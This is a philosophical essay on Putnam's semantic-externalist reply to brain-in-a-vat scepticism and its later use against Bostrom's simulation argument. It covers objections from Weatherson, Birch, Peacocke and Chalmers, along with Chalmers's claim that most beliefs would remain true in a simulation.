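# Putnam's semantic externalism as a reply to simulation scepticism

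## Putnam's argument that we are not brains in vats, and how it was tightened

A brain in a vat is a brain kept alive without a body and fed signals by a computer, so that its experience is like ours. Philosophers use the idea to raise scepticism about the external world, the view that nobody knows anything about the things around them. In the first chapter of *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that one version of the idea refutes itself. A brain that had spent its whole life in a vat could not use the words "brain" and "vat" to refer to brains and vats, so anyone who can wonder whether they are such a brain is not one. The argument gained a new use in 2003, when Nick Bostrom gave reasons to take seriously the simulation hypothesis, the claim that we have always been in a computer simulation. David Chalmers asked a separate question, whether our ordinary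 beliefs would even be false if that hypothesis were true.

### The sceptic's argument

René Descartes, in the *Meditations*, imagined a demon who makes him believe in a physical world that does not exist. Materialists reply that a mind is a physical system and could not exist in a world without matter. So, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* explains, the modern sceptic replaces the demon with a computer and leaves the victim a brain. The argument runs in the first person, and each reader can take "I" for themselves:

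1. I do not know that I am not a brain in a vat.
2. If I am a brain in a vat, I have no hands.
3. So I do not know that I have hands.

The reason for line 1 is that my experience would be the same either way. The step to line 3 relies on closure, the principle that someone who knows one thing, and knows that it entails another, is in a position to know the other. If I knew that I had hands, I could work out that I am not a handless brain. The sceptic holds that I can never know that, and concludes that I don't know that I have hands either. A sceptical hypothesis is one that I cannot rule out and that would make most of my beliefs about the world false. It threatens all those beliefs in the same way as it threatens my belief that I have hands.

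One reply, in the style of G. E. Moore, reverses the argument: I have hands, brains in vats have none, so I am not one. Tim Button's *Brains in vats and model theory* shows how easily this ends in stalemate, since the sceptic has just offered a reason to distrust the senses on which my belief in my hands rests. Putnam instead attacked line 1 by appealing to a view about meaning, rather than to anything that anyone sees or feels.

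### Words and surroundings

In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) asked readers to imagine Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different chemical, XYZ. People there call it "water", and nobody could tell it from water by look or taste. On Putnam's account, a person on Earth who says "water" refers to H2O, and that person's double on Twin Earth refers to XYZ, even though the two may be in the same psychological state. This is semantic externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends on the speaker's surroundings as well as on what is in the speaker's head.

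Putnam's 1981 book opens with marks that resemble a thing without referring to it. An ant crawling over sand leaves, by chance, a line that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and has not drawn him. In a second example, a Martian on a Mars without trees sees a blob of paint that happens to look like a tree and forms a mental image exactly like one of ours. Putnam concludes that the Martian's image does not represent a tree, because it has no causal connection to trees. He draws from such cases the causal constraint that a word can refer to a thing only if its use has a suitable causal connection to things of that sort.

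This premise is modest. Crispin Wright (1992), in *On Putnam's Proof That We Are Not Brains-in-a-Vat*, stresses that Putnam has to hold only that "elephant" would not refer to elephants if elephants had never had anything to do with our use of the word, and does not have to explain reference by causes or even suppose that anyone could. The connection can be long, as when we talk about dodos because earlier speakers met them. We can also refer to a thing that nobody has met by defining it in words that do satisfy the constraint, as Thorpe and Wright note in *Putnam's Proof Revisited*.

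### Putnam's scenario

Putnam starts from the familiar story in which an evil scientist removes your brain, puts it in a vat and wires it to a computer. In his version, all human beings, perhaps all sentient beings, are brains in a vat and always have been. Nobody put them there. The vat and the automatic machinery that tends it exist by what Putnam calls "some kind of cosmic coincidence". The machinery gives the brains a single collective hallucination, so that when one of them seems to speak, another seems to hear.

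The changes rule out the ways a brain's word "vat" might have referred to real vats. A brain that had once lived in a body would have learned the word in the ordinary way, and a brain whose ancestors had lived in bodies could have inherited it. Even a brain that had always been in a vat might have an indirect link to real vats. Jackman (2001), in *Semantic Pragmatism and A Priori Knowledge*, mentions artificial sense receptors, or a virtual world that changes with what happens outside it, and takes the possibility of such links to be why Putnam also removed the designer. The simulations in Bostrom's argument do have designers.

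Wright points out that the changes also help the sceptic. An evil scientist might not want to deceive the victim and might supply mostly true news about the world. Putnam's universe contains only brains and machinery, so almost everything I believe about the physical world would be false there if the brains' words meant what ours mean.

### Two claims

Putnam compared the thought that I am a brain in a vat with the thought that I do not exist. I can think either one only if it is false. Suppose a brain in the universe he imagines thinks the words "I am a brain in a vat". Its use of "vat" has never had the right sort of connection with real vats. The word might instead refer to vats "in the image", meaning in the brain's own course of experience, to the electronic impulses that produce those experiences, or to the features of the program that produce the impulses. On any of these readings,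 the sentence is true only if the brain is a brain in a vat in the image, or something of the kind. But the brain is hallucinating an ordinary life with a body, so its sentence is false. If its words refer to nothing, the sentence is not true either. And if we are not brains in a vat, our sentence "we are brains in a vat" is simply false.

This passage claims that the hypothesis is false whenever anyone states it, and that an envatted speaker's sentences may be true of features of the program. A reader can accept one claim without the other. Putnam hedged the second with the words "if we mean anything at all", and the Stanford Encyclopedia entry develops it further. It argues that recurring features of the program are the best candidates for what the brain's words refer to, because they cause the brain's uses of "tree" much as trees cause ours. The brain's "Here is a tree" is then true whenever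 the right part of the program is producing the right experience, so the brain is not in wholesale error, though Descartes would have thought it was. Putnam left the positive side of his theory almost entirely undeveloped, and Thorpe and Wright doubt whether any causal link available to such a brain would be enough for reference.

Putnam also called the hypothesis "(necessarily) false", which is too strong. As Thorpe and Wright observe, we might have been brains in a vat, in which case we would have had different concepts. The argument can establish at most that we are not in fact brains in a vat.

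### The short form

In 1986, Anthony Brueckner found a gap in the argument as Putnam had worded it. Whether I speak English or the "vat-English" of the envatted brains, my sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is false. To get from this fact about a sentence to the conclusion that I am not a brain in a vat, I have to add that the sentence is true if and only if I am a brain in a vat. This holds in English, but in vat-English the sentence has some other truth condition, to do with the program. So it seems I must first know that I speak English, which would require already knowing that I am not a brain in a vat.

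Wright's reconstruction of 1992 gives up talk of the sentence's truth and works with reference alone. He starts from disquotation, the principle that my own word "X" refers to X. The expression "brain in a vat" has a meaning in my language, so in my language it refers to brains in vats. In vat-English it does not. So my language is not vat-English, and if I were a brain in a vat it would be. Button's version is shorter still:

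1. When a brain in a vat uses the word "brain", it does not refer to brains.
2. When I use the word, it does.
3. So I am not a brain in a vat.

Neither version depends on what an envatted brain's words refer to, or on whether they refer at all.

Button defends line 1 with the example of Brian, a brain in Putnam's universe. Nobody in Brian's world has ever used the word "brain" while dealing with a brain in any relevant way. If his word still referred to brains, something intrinsic to the letters would have to connect them to brains, and Button follows Putnam in calling that a magical theory of reference. A sceptic could accept that theory without contradicting herself, but it is not among the assumptions we already hold, and she had promised to raise her doubt from those.

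Line 1 has had fewer critics than line 2. Jackman, one of them, argues that "vat" may work like "spoon" and apply to whatever plays a certain role, in which case a brain in a vat could apply it correctly to real vats. (Chalmers later made greater use of such neutral words, whose meaning stays the same for duplicate speakers in different surroundings.) "Brain" looks safer, since it more plausibly applies to things with a certain biological make-up. One might also ask how I know that the things I call brains or trees are not themselves features of a program. Putnam had held that we cannot know even that cats are animals without empirical investigation. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry answers by considering both possibilities. If trees are features of a program, then my belief that there are trees around me can be true in the vat, and the sceptic's conclusion does not follow. If they are not,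 the objection to line 1 fails.

Line 2 can be defended on the ground that I have only my own language in which to say what my words refer to, so I can only say that "brain" refers to brains. This does not commit me to the existence of brains, since I can say instead that the word refers to brains if it refers to anything, and adjust line 1 to match. The sceptic will want to argue in reverse that she is a brain in a vat, so her word "brain" does not refer to brains. Button answers that she then cannot state her worry, because if her word "brain" does not refer to brains, her claim that everyone is a brain in a vat does not express a thought about brains. Nor can she say that the word fails to refer to brains in everyday talk but succeeds in a philosophy seminar, because that would again treat reference as magic.

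### Do I know which language I speak?

Brueckner's worry still applies after the rewording. If semantic externalism is true, what my word "brain" refers to depends on surroundings I cannot discover by introspection. So it seems I am entitled to assert line 2 only once I know whether I speak English or vat-English.

Wright replies that a person can use a name properly without being able to say who bears it. Someone who has no idea who the Scarlet Pimpernel is still knows that "the Scarlet Pimpernel" denotes the Scarlet Pimpernel. In the same way, I can know that "snow" refers to snow, however little else I know about snow. Brueckner himself gave a similar answer in 1992. I know what "refers" means and what quotation marks do, so I can tell that disquotation holds in my language, whichever language it is.

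The argument depends on being stated in the first person. Wright tests this by replacing "I" with "CW", his own initials. You may know that CW's language disquotes, but it doesn't follow that CW's word "brain" refers to brains, because CW may be a brain in a vault of the British Museum, speaking a language that merely looks like yours. When I argue about my own words, I am using the same language I am arguing about, so I can infer that my word "brain" refers to brains.

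People often object that a brain in a vat could go through the same argument and wrongly convince itself that it is not one. It could use the same words, but it would not be thinking about brains, and anything it established would be true of its own situation. What it proves has no bearing on what I prove. The encyclopedia compares the brain to someone on Alpha Centauri who uses these sentences, with other meanings, to show that muons move rapidly. Noonan, in *Additional reflections on Putnam, Wright and Brains in Vats*, adds that the sceptic claims I cannot know I am not a brain in a vat *even if I am not one*. That entitles me, in answering her, to move from knowing that my sentence is true to knowing the truth it expresses.

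I find these replies good enough against a sceptic who states her hypothesis and asks me to consider it.

 

It is harder to say whether they help a person who has no opponent and is simply unsure. Thorpe and Wright compare Putnam's argument with one by Michael McKinsey: nobody could have the concept of water unless someone in their community had encountered water; I have the concept; so someone has encountered water. Most philosophers distrust this argument because it would establish a historical fact by reflection alone. A person who seriously doubted whether there had ever been any water would also have to doubt whether "water" expressed a concept at all. Putnam's argument has the same fault if a brain in a vat could have no thoughts, since doubting its conclusion would then mean doubting that I am thinking anything. If such a brain does have thoughts, only different ones, I can still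 trust that my words express concepts while I consider whether I am one. So the claim about the program matters after all, although the short form of the argument seemed to make it unnecessary. Thorpe and Wright conclude that the charge of begging the question is not proven.

### A predicament that we cannot put into words

Thomas Nagel, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), granted that a brain in a vat cannot think truly that it is one. He concluded that the sceptic should say instead that perhaps she cannot even think the truth about what she is, because she lacks the concepts and her circumstances prevent her from acquiring them. We can see that Brian is in this position, and Putnam's argument does not rule out that I am in a similar one.

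The objection bears on Putnam's real target, metaphysical realism, the view that the world is wholly independent of how we describe it. Button (2013), in *The Limits of Realism*, lists "Even an ideal theory might be radically false" among that view's principles. Putnam took the vat scenario to illustrate this possibility, and hoped that if the scenario was self-refuting, metaphysical realism would be refuted too. He had been a metaphysical realist himself. According to Dell'Utri (2016), in *Putnam's Conception of Truth*, he announced his alternative, internal realism, on which truth depends on our best ways of finding out, in December 1976. He renounced internal realism in November 1990, at the St Andrews conference where Wright first presented his reconstruction.

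Wright accepts the proof but, on grounds close to Nagel's, denies that it refutes realism. The proof rules out any predicament that we can describe but that would deprive us of the words to describe it. The realist holds that we might be in a predicament we cannot describe. Putnam replied in 1994 that anyone who specifies this predicament must use concepts that its victims would lack, such as those of causes, space or fundamental laws. Thorpe and Wright think the realist may avoid this objection by saying only that there are facts whose constituents we cannot refer to, and that these facts would matter enormously to us if we knew of them. This statement uses little more than logic and the concepts of reference and importance, and it is not obvious that any causal constraint applies to those.

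Nagel's possibility is a weak reason, though, to doubt that I have hands. Thorpe and Wright consider an abstract scenario in which my experience fits my beliefs perfectly but the beliefs are all false. The scenario doesn't explain why I have the experience. They compare a detective who has good evidence against Jon. A colleague who says only that perhaps Jon did not do it gives her nothing to investigate, but one who points out that Jon has an identical twin with a motive and access to the knife gives her a lead. The vat hypothesis is like the suggestion about the twin because it offers an explanation of my experience. Nagel's possibility is more a reminder of how much we might be missing, and Putnam's argument does not rule it out.

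### The recently envatted brain

Nearly everyone concedes that the argument does not show that I was not recently put in a vat. If scientists put my brain in a vat last night, I had already learned "brain" and "vat" in the ordinary way, and my words still refer to brains and vats. Line 1 of Button's argument is then false of my brain, and I can truly say that I am a brain in a vat.

The argument also does not recover its force if the brain stays in the vat until its words change their reference. In Wright's example, I fear that someone will move me, without my noticing, to a duplicate of Earth, where after ten years my word "Edinburgh" will refer to the duplicate city. Each year I could argue that anyone who has been there for ten years does not refer to Edinburgh by "Edinburgh", that I do, and so that I have not been there for ten years. The argument would be sound every time, but it would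 not reassure me, because once I had moved it would no longer be about the thing I feared. Wright thinks the proof does work for Putnam's own scenario, because a brain that has always been in a vat has no earlier vocabulary from which its words could have shifted.

A sceptic who supposes that I was envatted only recently leaves intact my beliefs about where I was born and what I was doing last week. Thorpe and Wright argue that this is enough to defeat her, since one of the things I knew last week was that nobody could keep a brain alive in a vat, let alone connect it to a convincing simulated world. Their reply depends on how recent the envatment was. They end with a case they do not refute, in which I was envatted a few years ago, after I had learned all my words but early enough for the program to have supplied everything I believe about what surgeons and computers can do. My words would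 still refer to brains and vats, but my evidence that envatment is impossible would have come from the vat.

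## Bostrom's simulation argument and the first externalist objections, from 2003

The sceptic who imagines a brain in a vat asks how I could rule out being one, without claiming that any such brain exists. In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a positive reason to think that we might be simulated, based on the sciences that a sceptic would ask us to doubt. He used estimates of how much computing a human mind needs and how much an advanced civilisation could do to ask how many simulated people such civilisations would create. From his answer, he derived a claim about how probable it is that we are among them.

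### Three possibilities and a fraction

Bostrom assumes that a suitable computer program would be conscious, as a brain is. He calls a civilisation "posthuman" once its powers, including its computing power, far exceed ours. Such a civilisation could run ancestor-simulations, which are simulations of its own history detailed enough to contain conscious people. Bostrom argues that at least one of three things is true:

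1. Almost no civilisations at our level survive to become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

The reason is a piece of arithmetic. Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations at our level that become posthuman, f_I the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and N_I the average number that an interested civilisation runs. Let H be the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman. For every H unsimulated people there are then f_P f_I N_I H simulated ones. Dividing the simulated people by the total, and cancelling H, gives the fraction of people with experiences like ours who are simulated:

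f_sim = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1)

Suppose that only one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, that only one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations, and that each interested civilisation runs a million. Then f_P f_I N_I is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100, and f_sim is 100/101, or about 99%. With the same N_I, f_sim would fall to a half only if the product of f_P and f_I fell to one in a million. Bostrom expects N_I to be enormous, so f_sim can be low only if f_P or f_I is very close to zero.

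H cancels out of the formula only if the civilisations that run simulations had, on average, about as many early inhabitants as the rest. Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki published a patch for this in 2011. Chalmers, in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, points out that many simulations would cover much less than a civilisation's whole history, though he thinks this changes the figures by only a couple of orders of magnitude. He gives more weight to the possibility that posthuman civilisations also produce large numbers of unsimulated beings with experiences like ours, such as robots, or people on planets rebuilt to re-enact history. Bostrom's argument needs the assumption that simulated people would outnumber these beings too.

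### From the fraction to a probability

Bostrom uses the indifference principle to get from the fraction of beings who are simulated to the probability that I am. Under this principle, if a known fraction of beings with experiences like mine are simulated, my confidence that I am simulated should equal that fraction. He compares this with a case about genes. If I know that 60% of people carry a certain stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects, and I know nothing else that bears on whether I carry it, I should be 60% confident that I do.

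Since I do not know f_sim, I have to spread my confidence over the three possibilities. For example, Birch (2012) argues in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism* that if I am 70% confident that civilisations like ours almost all die out or almost all lose interest, I should be at least 30% confident that almost everyone like me is simulated, and so at least roughly 30% confident that I am. Bostrom writes on his web page *The Simulation Argument* that we lack grounds for eliminating any of the three possibilities, and he does not conclude that we are probably simulated. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, reports that Bostrom has put the probability that we are simulated at about 20% and Chalmers at about 25%.

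### Two kinds of externalism

Critics have used two kinds of externalism against this argument, which are easy to confuse. Semantic externalism, on which Putnam relied, concerns what words refer to. Externalism about evidence is the view that two people with identical experiences can have different evidence if only one of them really sees a table. Someone whose brain was put in a vat last night illustrates the difference. Her word "table" still refers to tables, but according to an externalist about evidence, a neighbour looking at a real table has evidence that she lacks.

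The two views also answer Bostrom differently. Lim's *Why we are not living in the computer simulation* later tried to show that Putnam's argument extends to simulations. If it does, someone simulated all her life could not truly think that she was simulated. An externalist about evidence can allow her that thought, and holds only that people who are not simulated have good grounds for rejecting it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Chalmers cites, 19% chose epistemic externalism, the broader family that includes externalism about evidence, as the strongest response to scepticism about the external world, and 8% chose semantic externalism.

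### Do simulated people have our evidence?

Brian Weatherson was willing to accept everything in Bostrom's argument except the last step. In *Are You a Sim?* (2003), he asked what general rule could support the indifference principle. The rule cannot be that a person's confidence that she has a property should always match how common the property is, because she may know that few people like spaghetti westerns and also know that she does. Weatherson invented a property to show that the rule still fails when it is restricted to properties that a person does not know whether she has.

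He imagines Rat, a perfectly rational but otherwise ordinary person. Last night Rat stubbed her toe while drinking vodka, watching baseball and thinking about Bostrom's argument, and she is confident that nobody else has had an experience quite like it. A "suman" is either a human who has had such an experience or a simulated person who has not. Since hardly anyone has had it, there are about as many sumans as simulated people. If more than 90% of people are simulated, then by the restricted rule Rat should be more than 90% confident that she is simulated and more than 85% confident that she is a suman. But anyone who is both is a simulated person who has *not* had the experience. Rat would therefore have to be at least 75% confident that she did not have the experience, when she knows that she did.

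Bostrom's defenders can reply that the rule governs how confident Rat should be before she takes her evidence into account. They then also need the premise that her evidence does not favour either answer, which Weatherson disputes on externalist grounds. He argues that seeing a dagger provides different evidence from hallucinating one or having the matching experience in a simulation. A simulated person may be unable to tell that her evidence differs from Rat's, but that is an objection only if people always know exactly what their evidence is, which Weatherson, following Timothy Williamson, thinks implausible. He gets the same result from W. V. Quine's view that our evidence consists of irritations of the sense organs, since a simulated person has no sense organs. If Rat's evidence includes facts like these, it shows that she is human, however many simulated people share her experiences.

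Weatherson concludes that Rat violates no norm of reasoning if she is confident that she is human, even while knowing that most people like her are simulated. He does not conclude that she ought to be confident of this.

Bostrom (2005), in *The simulation argument*, replied that Weatherson had misread the indifference principle. Birch notes that the two agree that the principle applies only before a person takes her evidence into account, so they still disagree about whether the evidence favours either side. Bostrom also distinguished his argument from the traditional one about brains in vats, since he grants most of our ordinary beliefs and then offers empirical reasons for revising some of them. This makes the externalist's reply harder to defend. Pointing to the table in front of her may be a fair answer to a sceptic who has no reason for doubt, but it is less obviously an answer once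 the externalist accepts that nearly everyone who seems to see a table is simulated.

Bostrom had also defended the principle by imagining that everyone bets on whether they are simulated. If most people are, most of those who follow the principle will win. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Bostrom's Response to My Discussion of the Simulation Argument*, published Bostrom's warning that people who obstinately bet at other odds would soon use up their children's college funds. A reader of the exchange answered for the externalist that if everyone who claims to be Napoleon bets on it, all but one will go broke, but an externalist can still give the real Napoleon different advice. However, each claimant will think that advice is meant for him.

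### Cubes, cats and zebras

In 2024 Christopher Peacocke drew a bolder conclusion from a similar view of evidence. He argues that when I see a cube, my seeing it is part of my evidence, and I could not be seeing a cube unless there were one. So I can know that this is a cube. Peacocke thinks I can also work out, by philosophical reflection, that if this is a cube then I am not in a simulation, and so I can know that I am not in one. Chalmers sets out this argument and replies to it in *The Simulation Hypothesis*.

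The reflection has to rule out simulation realism, Chalmers's own thesis that the objects around us would be real even in a simulation. If that thesis were true, a simulated person could also see a cube. Chalmers chose not to rely on the thesis here. He argues instead that even if external evidence normally justifies my beliefs, it stops doing so once I learn that most people with my experiences are simulated.

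Suppose a reliable authority tells me that half the people in the world, chosen at random, have just taken a drug without noticing and are hallucinating a normal scene. I seem to see a cat, and in fact I have not taken the drug and the cat is real. Chalmers thinks I should be only 50% confident that I am seeing a cat. An externalist could say that the real cat is part of my evidence and that I should be very confident it is there, but Chalmers thinks this is clearly wrong. Now suppose I know that nine out of ten "zebras" in zoos are holograms. Even when I am looking at a real one, I should be 90% confident that it is a hologram. The same is true if the holograms fill every zoo in nine countries out of ten and I have no sign that my country is special. And if all the apparent tables are simulated in nine worlds out of ten, I should be 90% confident that my table is simulated and that I am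 too.

Most externalists can accept these verdicts, because they already allow other evidence to defeat the evidence of the senses. Chalmers mentions one exception, Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, who takes what she calls the "radical option" in *Unreasonable Knowledge* (2010). On this view, someone looking at a real zebra may still know that it is a zebra after hearing about the holograms, although it is now unreasonable for her to believe it. This view could save Peacocke's claim that we know we are not simulated, but it would be little help in deciding what to believe. Chalmers argues that, even on Lasonen-Aarnio's view, the reasonable course would be to think it likely that we are simulated.

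The examples are persuasive, but they include a kind of information that the simulation argument lacks. In the drug case, a reliable authority tells me how many people are hallucinating, and nothing in the story casts doubt on that authority. No authority has told us how many people are simulated. We estimate the number using physics and computer science, which we learned by observing the world whose reality is in question. An externalist can accept what Chalmers says about cats and zebras and still deny that we have comparable information about ourselves.

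### Does the argument undermine itself?

If I am simulated, the computers I have studied are simulated computers, and it is not clear why they should be a guide to what the simulators' machines can do. The physicist Max Tegmark, whom Chalmers quotes, put it bluntly: "the computational resources of your own (simulated) universe are irrelevant". Birch turned the worry into a careful objection. He finds that Bostrom's argument conflicts with at least one of these claims:

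- *Good evidence*: science supports claims about the physical limits of computing.
- *Impoverished evidence*: nothing in my evidence supports any claim that would tell against my being simulated, such as the claim that I have two physical hands.
- *Parity*: I am at least as well placed to know about my own body as about the physical limits of computing.

Bostrom needs good evidence to estimate how many simulations there could be, but he needs impoverished evidence to apply the indifference principle to himself. He can have both only if he denies parity and holds that we know more about the limits of posthuman computers than about our own hands. Birch calls this selective scepticism.

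One defence is that simulated computers at least set a minimum for the computing power of the simulators' world. Chalmers argues that if our world can support simulations, so can any world that contains it. Birch replies that the simulators would not have to build the powerful computers I seem to find around me, because they could produce the appearance of such machines by simulating a single observer's experiences. A simulated person can therefore be sure only that some posthuman civilisation was able to run at least one simulation, but Bostrom's argument depends on a great many.

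Bostrom has a different answer, which does not assume that our evidence is good whether or not we are simulated. If we are not simulated, we can take our evidence about computing at face value, and one of his three possibilities is true. If we are simulated, all three may be false, because our simulators might be able to run only a few simulations. So the argument now ends in four possibilities, the fourth being that we are simulated. Birch accepts that this result is interesting but denies that it makes it likely that I am simulated. He changes the case about genes to show why. Suppose I hear that 60% of people carry the DNA, but I also know that only people without it reliably hear the true figure. It is no longer obvious that I should be at least 60% confident that I carry it.

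On the forum LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky and a contributor writing as Benja objected to this part of Birch's paper. Suppose all I know is that *if* I am not simulated, then a fraction x of people are. Either the fraction is x, in which case the indifference principle sets my confidence that I am simulated at x, or it is something else and I am certainly simulated. If p is the probability that the fraction is x, my overall confidence should be xp + (1 − p), which is never less than x.

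Birch accepted the algebra but replied that it ignores who is likely to have accurate evidence. If the fraction is what it appears to be, then my evidence about it is accurate, and unsimulated people are much more likely than simulated people to have accurate evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that 99 in every 100 people are simulated, but that simulators reveal the true limits of computing to only one simulated person in a thousand. There is then only about one simulated person with accurate evidence for every ten unsimulated people, so someone with accurate evidence is only about 9% likely to be simulated.

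Benja replied that Birch was now rejecting the indifference principle he had earlier accepted, and suggested counting only people whose physics looks much like that of the outside world. This seems the better way to state what remains of the objection. It keeps the indifference principle and questions how many simulations have such physics. A faithful ancestor-simulation would have it, because its makers would be copying their own past. But I have no evidence from my experience that, if I am simulated, my simulators are historians who care about accuracy.

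Chalmers offers a more general reply. He argues that if our evidence about computing power is badly misleading, the most likely explanation is that we are in a simulation, and if it is not, the original argument applies. The first claim is doubtful, since scientists can also be wrong about computers for ordinary reasons, and Chalmers counts "sims take too much computer power" among the possibilities that would block the argument. He also concedes that if simulations tend to mislead the people in them, the argument can easily become a case for scepticism about certain kinds of scientific knowledge.

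### Who am I, or which world is this?

How much the charge of selective scepticism damages the simulation argument depends on which of two versions is used. In the first, I keep the usual picture of the world, add the simulations that our descendants will run, and conclude that I cannot tell which of the people in the picture is me. This works best when some of those people have exactly my experiences, as in a case invented by the philosopher Adam Elga and retold by Chalmers. Dr Evil is about to press a button that will destroy the Earth. The Earth's defenders make ten exact duplicates of him, with the same experiences, and tell him that they will torture any duplicate who presses the button. By the indifference principle, he should think he is ten times as likely to be one of the duplicates as the original, so he should not press it. Birch allows that selective doubt can be reasonable here,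 because Dr Evil and his duplicates live in the same world, and he can wonder which of them he is without doubting anything about that world.

But our descendants' simulations are unlikely to repeat anyone's experience in every detail. Weatherson (2004), in *Philosophy in the Newspapers*, suggested that perhaps no other being has experiences indistinguishable from mine. If so, the plausible form of the indifference principle does not make it probable that I am simulated. On the usual picture, no future simulated person will see the particular scratches on my desk, so I can tell who I am from the scratches.

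That looks like a poor reason for confidence. If a machine copied a woman's whole experience except for the exact pattern of rain on her window, it would be absurd for her to conclude from the raindrops that she was the original. We can see why by running the argument the other way, starting before I have observed anything. One possible world has one unsimulated history and nine simulated ones, and someone in the unsimulated history sees these scratches. Nine other possible worlds have the same design, but in each of them the scratches appear in a different simulated history. Scratches on a desk are no more likely to occur in the unsimulated history than in any of the others, so I should begin with equal confidence in all ten worlds. Seeing the scratches doesn't change this, because they occur in all ten. If these are the only worlds I consider, I should be 90% confident that I am simulated.

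This gives the selective scepticism a rationale. I keep my belief that the world contains few unsimulated histories and many simulated ones, and give up my belief about which of them is mine. But I have to decide in advance which worlds are alike enough to deserve equal confidence, and philosophers have no agreed rule for this. For example, a factory makes cubes with edges of up to one metre. The chance that the next cube's edge is shorter than half a metre is one half if I spread my confidence evenly over lengths, but one eighth if I spread it evenly over volumes. Weatherson's sumans raise the same difficulty, because sorting people differently changes the answer that indifference gives.

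The reasoning also applies beyond Bostrom's ancestor-simulations. Even if our descendants were going to simulate only intelligent birds, I would have to consider worlds in which intelligent birds simulate humans and mislead them about what they will go on to simulate. How seriously to take those worlds depends less on what we have discovered about computers than on their prior probability, and the traditional sceptic can also ask how probable a world of brains in vats was before we had any evidence.

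## Chalmers's case that most beliefs would be true in a simulation, 2003 to 2016

The sceptic's argument has two premises: that I cannot rule out being a brain in a vat, and that if I am one I have no hands. Putnam attacked the first, and an externalist about evidence can do the same. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003), Chalmers granted the first and attacked the second. He wrote the paper for the official website of *The Matrix*, a film in which machines keep human beings in pods and feed their brains a simulated city. It appeared in print in 2005. Until shortly before he wrote it, he had thought it obvious that brains in vats would be badly wrong about the world.

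Chalmers uses "matrix" to mean any artificially designed computer simulation of a world. A person is "envatted" if their mind receives its inputs from a matrix and sends its outputs back to it. His version of the simulation hypothesis is that I am envatted and always have been. He starts with a simulation that tracks every particle of a universe throughout its history, and later considers simulations that need less computation.

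### Three hypotheses about the world

Chalmers compares being envatted with a combination of three claims:

- *Computation*: the processes that physics describes consist of computational processes at a deeper level.
- *Mind and body*: my mind is, and always has been, outside physical space and time, but it receives perceptions from the physical world and acts on it.
- *Creation*: beings outside physical space and time created the physical world.

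I cannot conclusively rule out any of these three claims. Edward Fredkin proposed the first, that the universe is fundamentally a kind of computer. Descartes held something like the second, and many religious people believe the third.

None of these three claims is a sceptical hypothesis. If computation underlies physics, electrons still exist and are made of bits, much as molecules are made of atoms. Perhaps bits cannot exist without something to carry them, as voltages do in an ordinary computer, and Chalmers allows for a further level that does this. If Descartes was right about minds, people still have bodies and go for walks. If a god made the world, my hands are part of what the god made. A physicist who thought electrons were fundamental would have to change her mind, and so would an atheist, but most everyday beliefs would still be true. Combining the three claims would not make any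 more of these beliefs false, because the claims concern different matters: what the world consists of, where my mind is and how everything began.

Chalmers then adds that the creators designed the computation as a simulation of a world, and argues that the resulting combined hypothesis is equivalent to the hypothesis that I am envatted. If I accept the combined hypothesis, I accept that my mind exchanges signals with a physical world, that this world consists of computation, and that someone designed the computation as a simulation. So my mind exchanges signals with an artificially designed simulation, which is what being envatted means. If I instead accept that I am envatted, I accept that a realm contains my mind and a computer, that beings in that realm set up the program, and that the program exchanges signals with my mind. This is how things would have to be for the combined hypothesis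 to be true. Anyone who accepts either hypothesis should therefore accept the other, and if I would still have hands under the combined hypothesis, I would still have them if I were envatted.

The argument adapts to other scenarios. In Bostrom's simulations, the computer also runs the minds, so the argument omits the claim about mind and body, provided that a computed mind can be conscious. Putnam's universe of brains and automatic machinery has no designers, so the argument omits the claim about creation. Chalmers later stated the argument in *Précis of Reality+* with only the claims about computation and creation, under the name "the it-from-bit creation hypothesis".

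### "A simulation is not reality"

An obvious objection is that envatment guarantees only a simulation of physical processes, whereas the combined hypothesis requires physical processes. Chalmers does not reply that simulating a thing always produces the thing. He relies on two principles about computation, considered abstractly as a pattern of states and of rules for moving between them:

1. Any abstract computation that could be used to simulate physical space and time could turn out to underlie real physical processes.
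2. If an abstract computation could underlie physical processes, it makes no difference to whether it does so how the computation is carried out.

The argument for the first principle is that a full simulation has an element for every particle, and these elements change in step with the particles, so the simulation has all the causal detail that physics could need. The argument for the second starts from a case in which physicists discover a computational level beneath electrons and ask what implements it. None of the many answers they might consider would lead them to say that electrons had never existed. One possible answer is that somebody built that level as a simulation.

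Chalmers adds the condition that when a person sees a table, the part of the computation that simulates the table must cause their experience in the right sort of way. If nobody has this causal connection to the computer running a simulation, it is only a simulation. An envatted person has the connection by definition.

The second principle is easier to doubt. A table has legs at its corners, but the parts of a computer that simulate the legs may be scattered anywhere. Someone who thinks we know directly what spatial arrangement is will say that this computer contains nothing arranged like a table. Chalmers answers that our spatial words refer to whatever relations in the world cause our spatial experiences. Physicists already take seriously the idea that space arises from something non-spatial, without denying that objects can be next to each other.

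### Two verdicts on Putnam

Chalmers thinks Putnam may be right that I cannot truly say "I am a brain in a vat". He compares this with "I am in the Matrix". The name "the Matrix" refers to a particular system that I have seen in a film and that belongs to the world I perceive, so I cannot be inside it. But I could still be in *a* matrix. In the same way, "brain" may be tied to a biological kind in the world I perceive, but "envatted" is not, because Chalmers defined it using general, neutral words such as "computer" and "simulation". A lifelong brain in a vat could therefore think truly that it was envatted, even if it could not think truly that it was a brain in a vat. He concludes that Putnam's line of reasoning is "ultimately a red herring".

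In *Twenty-First Excursus*, Chalmers gives an exact test for neutral words. A word is not neutral if two speakers whose minds work in the same way and who have the same conscious experiences could use it to refer to different things. The test excludes cases where a speaker relies on other people to settle what the word means, since almost any word, even "zero", can vary in that way. "Two", "friend" and "cause" seem to be neutral, but "water" is not, because of Twin Earth.

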